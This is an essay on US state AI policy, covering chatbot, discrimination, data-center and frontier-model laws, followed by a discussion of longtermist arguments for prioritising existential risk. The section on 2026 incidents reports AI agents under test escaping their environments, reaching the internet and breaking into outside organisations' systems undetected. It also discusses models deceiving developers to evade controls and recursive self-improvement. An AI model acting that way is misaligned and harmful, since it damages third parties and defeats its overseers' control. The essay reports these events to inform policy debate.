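Colorado's AI Act did not do well, which suggests that a harm isn't always dealt with just because it is already happening. The state passed the act in 2024 to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or disability. It covered decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care, and companies already made many of these decisions with the help of AI.

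The act never took effect in its original form. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, under pressure from Governor Jared Polis, they replaced much of it with a weaker duty to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, as the Los Angeles Times reports. Colorado's legislature was still open to other AI laws. CAID (2026) counted 38 Colorado bills since 2021 that were mainly about AI, 13 of which became law. Other states also gave up on broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, which Babwah Brennen writes collapsed almost entirely in 2026.

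In the same session, Colorado passed its chatbot law. Both laws dealt with harms that were already happening, in the same state and under the same governor, so something else must explain the different outcomes. One possible explanation is whether anyone can identify the victims. A woman whom a hiring program rejects because of her race usually doesn't know that a program rejected her, let alone why, so she is unlikely to testify. Researchers can show that such programs reject too many people like her, but they often can't say which of those people would otherwise have got the job.

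The difference in cost between the two laws is at least as good an explanation. The discrimination law covered many employers, banks and landlords, while the chatbot law mainly concerned a few technology companies and exempted much of what they sell. Trump's order also favored the chatbot law by listing child safety among the subjects on which the federal government should leave state laws alone. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have steered states toward child safety in 2026, though he expects the subject would have drawn plenty of attention anyway. California and New York had already passed their first chatbot laws before Trump signed the order.

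One case isn't enough to tell which explanation matters more, but the rewritten law may help to test the first. If companies tell people when AI has influenced a decision, some will sue or complain, and the harm will have identifiable victims. If legislators still show no interest, the cost to business was probably the bigger obstacle.

### Who wrote the chatbot bills

Cynthia Montoya, Juliana's mother, asked Colorado legislators for a law to protect children from chatbots. She told NPR that Representative Sean Camacho, one of the bill's sponsors, said she would be invited to give input, but she heard nothing for weeks, and the bill appeared in February 2026 without her input. The nonprofit Healthier Colorado had helped write the bill. An anonymous source told NPR that the nonprofit had worked with Google.

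The law excludes 12 categories of chatbot, including those inside search engines and those marketed for business productivity. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks Google could use these exemptions for Gemini, and OpenAI and Anthropic might claim them for ChatGPT and Claude. The law also requires companies that know a user is a minor to take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content. A lawyer who represented Montoya objects that companies will decide for themselves what is feasible. Camacho responds that the law had to allow ordinary commercial uses, such as chatbots for insurers or theme parks.

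Much of the evidence about Google's part in Colorado is anonymous or secondhand, but the texts of the bills are more reliable. Transformer found that the six bills modeled on Oregon's law made mostly the same changes to it. Five exempted chatbots housed within another service, and the bills also limited who could sue and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. Google publicly supported three of the six, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. An industry group that includes Google said it hadn't seen a model bill, but that Google was consistent about what it wanted.

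Lobbying probably explains the contents of these bills better than it explains their subject. Technology companies had no reason to want a law on chatbots until families and legislators were demanding one. After that, a narrow law was better for them than a strict one, and a lobbyist with a finished draft could save a part-time legislator a lot of work. Copies of such drafts would increase the number of bills and make states look more determined to protect children than the texts justify. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who opposed the Hawaii bill, worried that legislators would feel they had fixed the problem when they hadn't. If he is right, a weak law can use up the attention that a present harm has drawn.

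The industry hasn't prevented stricter laws everywhere. New York's October 2026 law bans chatbots from flattering children, encouraging them to keep secrets or claiming to have feelings, and it allows the attorney general to ask for a chatbot to be shut down, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Several of the law's terms are vague, and nobody knows yet how courts will interpret them.

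### Data centers

Counts are especially misleading for data centers, because the number of laws barely changed between 2025 and 2026 while their content changed a lot. States had passed 27 data-center laws in 2025 by July 1, and 28 by the same date in 2026. For about 15 years, nearly all such laws had given data centers tax breaks. Babwah Brennen reports that in 2026, for the first time, both Republican-led and Democratic-led states passed laws to restrict or oversee them. Oklahoma required large users to pay the electricity costs they cause, Idaho limited where data centers can get water for cooling, and Washington and Maine cut back tax exemptions. Maine's legislators also passed a temporary ban on new data centers, but the governor vetoed it.

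In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies are unlikely to have drafted these measures to protect themselves, so the measures are better evidence than the chatbot bills that a nearby harm can get action without the industry's help. But the number of measures is a poor guide to their effect, because a company that loses a vote in one town can build in the next. Dozens of local restrictions may change where data centers are built without much reducing how many there are.

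## How California, New York and Illinois came to regulate catastrophic AI risk

California and New York passed laws regulating frontier models in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026, although no AI system had killed people or destroyed property on anything like the scale these laws describe. Bereaved parents help explain the chatbot laws, and electricity bills help explain the restrictions on data centers, but neither explains the frontier model laws. Legislatures therefore sometimes act on dangers that have no precedent.

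A law on catastrophic AI risk can still do very little to reduce that risk, so the requirements in these laws matter, as do the concessions their sponsors made to get them signed.

### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

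California's bill required a developer to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before starting to train it. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

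Wiener had already made large concessions. An earlier draft of his bill would have exempted developers from some duties only if they could give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one. In August 2024 he also dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, criminal penalties for lying to the state, and the attorney general's power to sue over careless safety practices before any harm occurred.

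Both chambers passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it would miss dangerous uses of small models and burden harmless uses of large ones. He also wanted regulation to be based on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank).

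The objection about size probably mattered less than it seems, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by the computing power used to train them. Its drafters admitted this was an imperfect measure, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). The demand for evidence is harder to meet, because nobody can produce a record of AI catastrophes before one happens.

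On the day of the veto, Newsom signed a law expanding the state's study of AI threats, including those that could cause mass casualties, according to a release from the Governor of California (2024). He also asked a group of experts to propose a better approach.

### The experts' case for acting without a precedent

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They wrote that governments can reasonably act on harms nobody has yet observed. For example, no one needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. They weren't sure that the warnings about the most extreme AI risks were right, but thought the consequences of inaction would be very serious if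 they were.

The nuclear comparison is only partly convincing. Physicists could estimate the energy of an atomic bomb before they tested one, but no comparable theory predicts what a future AI model will do. The experts did have some evidence about present models. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that, after the experts' March draft, developers disclosed jumps in their models' capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

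The group recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside evaluations. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) presents this approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law first makes them disclose what they know, which legislators can then use to write better laws.

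This works only if the first clear sign of a danger comes early enough to pass a second law and put it into effect. If it comes later, a disclosure law would still help, because legislators might otherwise miss the sign, but it wouldn't be enough. Ziosi and colleagues themselves expect California to need more than SB 53. Their group isn't neutral about the approach, because two of its members, Cuéllar and Singer, also worked on the 2025 report. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates.

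### What the three states enacted

Under SB 53, an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage counts as a catastrophic risk only if a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave fatal medical advice to 60 people over a year wouldn't qualify.

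California's *SB 53* requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to closely follow SB 53.

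| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties or damage | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
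| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Amendments to the RAISE Act lowered its casualty threshold, so the law covers somewhat smaller catastrophes. But under both signed laws, companies mostly write their own safety rules, and the state checks that they comply.

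Illinois's SB 315, by Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, is similar to the California and New York laws but also requires independent audits of certain large developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

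### Why they passed without a disaster

Politicians have little reason to spend public money on a disaster that may never come, as the levee example showed. The frontier-model laws largely avoid this problem because they cost the public very little. California needs staff to read reports and enforce SB 53, but it doesn't have to raise taxes, cut services or build anything.

The laws also apply to far fewer companies than Colorado's discrimination law covered, because only a handful of frontier developers exceed the $500 million revenue threshold. Covering fewer companies doesn't necessarily make a law easier to pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that when a few companies bear the cost of a law and the wider public shares the benefits, the companies have a strong reason to fight it and most other people barely notice. He added that such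 laws often depend on a determined advocate.

Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53 and said they preferred federal rules, according to The SF Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). But Anthropic supported it, so legislators didn't face a united industry. The Independent reports that Anthropic argued the bill made official what many developers already did voluntarily. If so, the law required little new work from those developers, but it still stops them from quietly abandoning the practice when a competitor does.

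Both states had a determined advocate of the kind Wilson described. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed his first bill. A committed sponsor can matter a great deal when other legislators have no strong reason to object. The Senate passed an earlier text of SB 53 by 37–0, but perhaps only Wiener was willing to spend two years on the subject. Legislatures may therefore be able to act on an unprecedented danger even if most of their members rarely think about it.

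Companies could also estimate what the new duties would cost them. The fine for one violation of SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that must publish a framework. If developers instead had to pay for the damage their models caused, a single catastrophe could bankrupt them.

All three laws had committed sponsors, regulated few companies, cost the public little and emphasized disclosure, so comparing them can't show which of these factors mattered most. SB 1047 provides some evidence because it had the same sponsor as SB 53 and would also have applied to few companies, but its duties were much stronger. The legislature still passed it. A committed sponsor and low public cost were apparently enough for legislators, while Newsom also wanted lighter duties.

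### Whether weaker duties were the price

New York's legislature also passed a strong bill, which the governor then had softened. Legislators in both states voted for more than their governors would accept, which counts against the claim that legislatures ignore unprecedented dangers. But some may have voted yes because they expected a veto or a rewrite. Such a vote lets a legislator please supporters of regulation without ever having to defend the law's effects.

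Weakening SB 53 probably helped to get Newsom's signature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, and Wiener based it on the work of Newsom's own experts. Some of the later cuts are harder to defend as necessary. In July 2025, according to the committee, the bill covered developers with revenue above $100 million, required independent audits from 2030, and let the attorney general update its definitions. The final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and dropped the other two provisions.

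These changes didn't win over the main opponents. OpenAI still didn't endorse the bill (Fortune, 2025), and Newsom signed it despite the industry's lobbying. He might have accepted audits too, especially since his experts favored outside evaluation. But nobody can know which provision would have led to a second veto, and Wiener had good reason to be careful after Newsom vetoed his first bill.

The Illinois law suggests that requiring audits had become politically easier within ten months. Illinois legislators normally finish their spring session at the end of May, so they had probably voted before news broke in July that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Developers had already prepared safety frameworks for California, so Illinois only had to require that someone check them. A weak first law can make a stronger second one easier to pass in this way, or harder if legislators decide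 they have dealt with the problem. New York's amended law followed California's closely and added no audits, which at least shows that states can copy a weak law without improving on it.

### Preemption and the exemption for child safety

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A federal AI law could set a *floor*, which every state must meet but may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which stops states from going further. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

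President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for national standards, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). An executive order can't preempt a state law, but this one also directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. The draft must exempt state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and the state government's own use of AI.

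The exemption favors laws on near harms. A legislator choosing between a bill to protect children from chatbots and a frontier-model bill knows that the president has promised not to ask Congress to preempt the first. Even if both bills would pass, the second is more likely to be preempted. But the exemption limits only what the administration proposes to Congress, so it doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

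The order didn't stop states from regulating catastrophic risk either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following year. The order may have discouraged legislators in states where nobody was as committed as Wiener or Bores, but there is no record of the bills they decided not to introduce.

Newsom responded to the order in the Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), naming children and older adults as people whom California protects. Although he had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier, he emphasized vulnerable groups rather than catastrophe when he set out what was at stake. Like the associations of state officials that defended state laws the same month, he had good reason to choose the most popular examples.

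After the November 2026 elections, preemption looked less threatening to the three laws. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, so that it would preempt only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill would also require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build new models. But Trump could veto it, and the new Democratic majorities are too small to override him without Republican votes.

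### The incidents of 2026

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments, reached the open internet and broke into real organizations' systems. The California governor's office counted dozens of cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Some of the hacking went unnoticed for months, according to the governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

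These incidents were small-scale precedents for loss of control. They show that developers can fail to contain a model they are actively testing, which legislators in 2025 had to infer from laboratory experiments. Nobody is known to have died, and the agents came nowhere near causing the deaths that SB 53 describes. The incidents also don't show that a model could escape permanently or would want to harm people.

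They also exposed a gap in SB 53. Losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which implies more than $1 billion in damage or serious crimes on a similar scale. A break-in at one company that hurts nobody would usually meet neither condition. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Some incidents might fall under that provision, but a company could dispute it.

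SB 1047, which was vetoed, would probably have covered more of the break-ins. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this increased the risk of a critical harm, and developers would have had 72 hours to report such an incident. The bill might not have prevented any of the break-ins, but it would have given the state a stronger claim to hear about them quickly.

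On September 3, 2026, the sponsors of all three laws called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked the frontier developers to agree immediately on a framework that would let outsiders verify each company's compliance and would slow development until safety work caught up.

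The five legislators said they still wanted governments to act but thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could. They thought coordinated efforts to slow development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They had written the strongest state laws, so this was an admission that they expected disclosure alone to achieve little. The weakness of their proposal is that it relies on voluntary cooperation between companies that they describe as racing each other.

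### From incidents to new proposals

That month Newsom signed two more California bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for approving independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires every frontier developer to be audited, but if legislators later pass such a requirement, it could take effect sooner because the systems for approving and registering auditors would already be in place.

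On September 18, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to publish the application rules for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and to start running the registry by December 1, 2027. He also gave it until November 16, 2026, to recommend changes to California's safety laws. It had to consider putting evaluators inside AI companies, having outsiders verify safety frameworks, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones.

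Two of these ideas came from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

The agency developed its recommendations with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom presented them on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations go well beyond SB 53.

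| Subject | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Licensed evaluators test models during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days | Usually within 48 hours, including loss of control that injures nobody |
| Shutdown | Not required | Developers need a tested shutdown plan, and the state can order a shutdown |
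| AI that does AI research | No specific limits | Developers disclose how much computing power it uses, and the state can cap it |

A shutdown order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of humans losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

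The cap on the share of computing power used for AI research is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, and that successor designs another. If each model is better at AI research than the one before, progress could become too fast for people to check. The cap would slow this progress, provided the law defines "AI research" in a way that companies can't easily evade.

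Much of the plan depends on the evaluators, and they may not be very independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so they can keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the agency suggests the state consider assigning evaluators to companies. But Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who otherwise praised the proposals, noted that they leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the evaluators. His comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions that includes none from opponents.

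The November recommendations cover only catastrophic risk and leave out discrimination, job losses and children's mental health. A supporter of the distraction hypothesis might object to these omissions, but Newsom had signed 13 bills to protect children from technology on September 10, eight days before he ordered this work (photo caption in Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The people who wrote the recommendations also told CalMatters that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test models for other harms. Work on catastrophic risk would then help with other harms, which is the reverse of the carry-over that Trippenbach and colleagues hoped for. It has the same limit, because different harms need different tests.

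### Whether the incidents were focusing events

The main provisions of the three frontier-model laws predate the incidents, so the laws weren't reactions to them. The incidents didn't prompt SB 813 or AB 1405 either, because both had been before the legislature since early 2025. They may have made these two bills easier to pass or sign, which would fit Kingdon's view that a brief opportunity benefits people who already have a proposal ready.

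The case that the break-ins influenced policy is much stronger for Newsom's September order. He listed them among his reasons, and the changes he requested match them. General unease about AI wouldn't explain why he wanted a new definition of reportable incidents. A longstanding preference for kill switches can't explain the order either, because Newsom had moved toward measures he rejected in 2024.

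A researcher resigned from Anthropic that month and warned that AI could kill everyone, and at nearly the same time Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. Newsom is also a likely 2028 presidential candidate who benefits from contrasting himself with Trump. SB 53 already required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). Some strengthening of the law was therefore likely at some point, but the incidents best explain why Newsom demanded recommendations within two months and asked for those particular changes.

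They probably drew attention to the issue more than they raised concern about it. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that even before them, about three quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety tests for advanced AI. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to work on reducing AI risk, and he wants California to adopt the recommendations. He also reports that the speaker of the Assembly has promised to make AI safety a top priority. The midterm exit poll may have encouraged that promise, although it didn't measure concern about catastrophe separately.

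None of the recommendations is law yet, and the legislature returns on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has said he will work quickly with legislators on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin noticed that Becerra didn't mention the cap on computing power for AI research. The omission may mean nothing, since his statement was short, but recursive self-improvement is also the danger on the list that the break-ins illustrate least. The break-ins give legislators a concrete reason to want faster incident reports and effective shutdown powers, whereas the case for the cap still rests on an argument about what future models might do.

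Timing could also weaken the result. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats hold that many seats, but a few reluctant members could demand concessions. A special session could pass the same bill with a simple majority, and the law would take effect about three months after the session ended. Becerra would first have to decide that the danger justified calling one.

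## Moral and economic arguments for putting existential risk first

Whether a danger justifies a special session, or any public money, depends on how likely it is, how much a government can reduce it and how much people would lose. People who want to prioritize existential risk make two arguments about the loss. The first includes everyone who might live in the future if humanity survives. The second includes only people alive now, and uses the accounting that governments already apply to road safety and air pollution. The two arguments support different policies, and some objections that defeat the first do not apply to the second.

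### The argument from future people

Schubert and colleagues adapted their experiment from the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares a war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so survivors of the first war could still have most of human history ahead of them.

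Nick Bostrom put numbers on this idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) then has an expected value, or average weighted by probability, of 10^16 × 10^−8 = 100 million lives saved. Bostrom considered his figures conservative because he left out space settlement and conscious software.

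In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away. They test this view by asking what $100 can achieve. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. They compare this with three ways of protecting the far future, under three estimates of how many future people to expect. The lowest estimate, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years. The highest, their main estimate, gives some weight to space settlement and digital minds.

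| Lives saved per $100 | 10^14 future people | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Pandemic prevention | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For the AI row, they assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen work would remove 1 percent of that risk. The $1 billion therefore buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and $100 buys a 1 in a trillion chance. If 10^14 people are still to come, $100 saves an expected 100 lives.

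On the lowest estimate of the future population, only AI safety work beats bednets, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves. On the higher estimates, almost every option beats bednets, but those estimates depend on the largest imagined futures. A 50 percent chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number of future people, while a 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the lowest estimate by 100.

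The calculation also depends on moral assumptions. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead bases the priority of existential risk on four claims: it matters that people exist in the future, each further period of flourishing adds no less than the one before, future benefits should not be discounted, and expected value should be maximized even in gambles with long odds and huge stakes. Someone who rejects any one of these claims may reach a different conclusion.

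### The Ramsey formula and earlier lives

Greaves and MacAskill count a life in the year 3000 as much as a life today. Governments, on the other hand, routinely discount future costs and benefits, and economists often justify the rate with a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928):

*r* = ρ + η × *g*

- ***r*** is the social discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses weight each year.
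- **ρ** (rho) is pure time preference, the weight that a benefit loses only because it comes later.
- ***g*** is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
- **η** (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

The second term reflects that future people will probably be richer. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and η is 1.5, an extra dollar does about 3 percent less good with each year that passes, even if everyone counts equally.

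The formula became famous through a dispute over climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1 percent for ρ, 1 for η and 1.3 percent for *g*, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent for ρ, 2 for η and 2 percent for *g*, which gives 5.5 percent. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

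For existential risk, the second term matters much less. Being richer doesn't make death a smaller loss, so the argument depends mainly on ρ. Suppose ρ is 1 percent a year and the population and its quality of life stay constant. Everything that happens more than a century from now then gets at most 37 percent of the total weight, however long humanity lasts, so the far future could never outweigh the near future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument.

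Greaves and MacAskill say that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference, the practice of giving wellbeing less weight just because it comes later, since the date on which someone suffers seems no more relevant than the place. Ramsey thought the practice came "merely from the weakness of the imagination". Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 percent of economists with expertise on discounting agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

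One common defense of discounting is that future people may not exist. Stern gave this as the reason for his 0.1 percent discount rate, but it concerns how probable future lives are, not how much they matter. Kenneth Arrow offered a stronger defense. He argued that if every later generation counts fully, and savings can benefit very many of them, people today ought to give up a huge share of their income, which he thought was more than morality could demand. A third defense is that people may owe more to their contemporaries, as parents owe more to their own children. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this kind of partiality would justify discounting the future steeply enough to matter.

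Arrow's point and the one about contemporaries concern how much people must sacrifice for a later life. Neither shows that the life is worth less. A government could therefore use a ρ of zero to judge how bad extinction would be and still limit what it asks of its citizens.

### How long humanity can expect to survive

Even without discounting, the future is valuable only if humanity survives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists greatly overstate how much of the future they can save.

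His first objection concerns Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, which is a change in the chance that humanity survives all ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, that chance is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For the chance to reach even a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8), the risk would have to fall below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. People today can perhaps lower the risk in their own century, but they have little influence over the risk in the year 500,000.

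His second objection is that saving humanity from one danger leaves it exposed to all the others. If the total risk stays at 20 percent per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries (0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 and so on adds up to 4). Preventing extinction this century would then add four centuries of human life on average, rather than ten million.

This changes the AI row of the table a lot. If each century has 10 billion lives and the same risk *r*, lowering this century's risk by an amount *a* saves *a* × 10 billion / *r* lives. For Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion, *a* is 1 in 100,000. If *r* is 20 percent, that comes to 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100. The lowest figure in the AI row was 100, while this one is only twice the figure for bednets.

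Pessimism about the future therefore weakens the longtermist argument. But someone who thinks the total risk is 20 percent probably also thinks the AI risk is well above 0.1 percent. If the AI risk is 10 percent, and $1 billion still removes 1 percent of that risk, then $100 saves 5 lives, 200 times as many as the same money spent on bednets. Thorstad's objections rule out the astronomical numbers, but AI work can still come first if $1 billion can realistically remove 1 percent of the risk.

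Thorstad's own example is a $250 billion program that would reduce the risk of a biological extinction by 1 percent. In one published model, it costs $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad adds a 20 percent background risk and assumes that the program works only in this century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health programs save a year of life for about $100. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for one, so the program might pass a government's test even though it is far less cost-effective than distributing bednets.

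The main reply to Thorstad is that the present may be unusually dangerous. If humanity gets through the next century or two and the risk then falls permanently to almost nothing, humanity can expect a long future, and the estimated value of preventing extinction now is again very large. But a high risk today is no reason to expect that fall, so longtermists need some other reason, such as settlements on other planets or much better institutions.

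### Cluelessness and tiny probabilities

Other critics doubt that anyone can predict the effects of their actions over such periods. Even a shopping trip changes who meets whom, and so which people exist centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill answer that nobody has any reason to expect these effects to be better for one trip than another, so they cancel out. But work on AI safety has an intended effect, and they think it is more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

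A harder version of the objection is that important considerations may not have occurred to anyone yet. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the future by forcibly spreading Christianity and never thought of promoting science. People today may be missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a decision-maker can treat "everything I haven't thought of" as one more possibility and act on the best estimate available.

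That shows how to include ignorance in the calculation, but not which number to use. If a program had a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit would be 2 percent of what its supporters claimed. The possibility of harm isn't far-fetched, since *Nature*'s editors thought talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI. Greaves and MacAskill list cluelessness among the weakest points of their case.

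They also list *fanaticism*, the willingness to give up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. One of their examples is a choice between saving 1,000 lives for sure and a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives on average, but it almost certainly saves no one, and the 1,000 people die.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives two replies to the charge of fanaticism. First, avoiding fanaticism has strange consequences too. In a series of gambles, each with a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a vastly larger prize, someone who takes the first and refuses the last must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large improvement because of a tiny drop in probability. Second, the real probabilities aren't that small. Wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive isn't considered fanatical,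 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe is ten times the risk of dying on that drive.

The second reply works better for governments than for individuals. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, a $10,000 donation might lower the risk by only one in ten billion. A legislature that controls billions of dollars has an ordinary chance of making a difference, if the estimates of effectiveness are right.

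### People who might never exist

Many people think an action can be bad only if it is bad for someone, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but nobody would exist afterward to be harmed by the loss of future centuries. On this view, killing Parfit's last 1 percent is about as bad as killing any other 1 percent.

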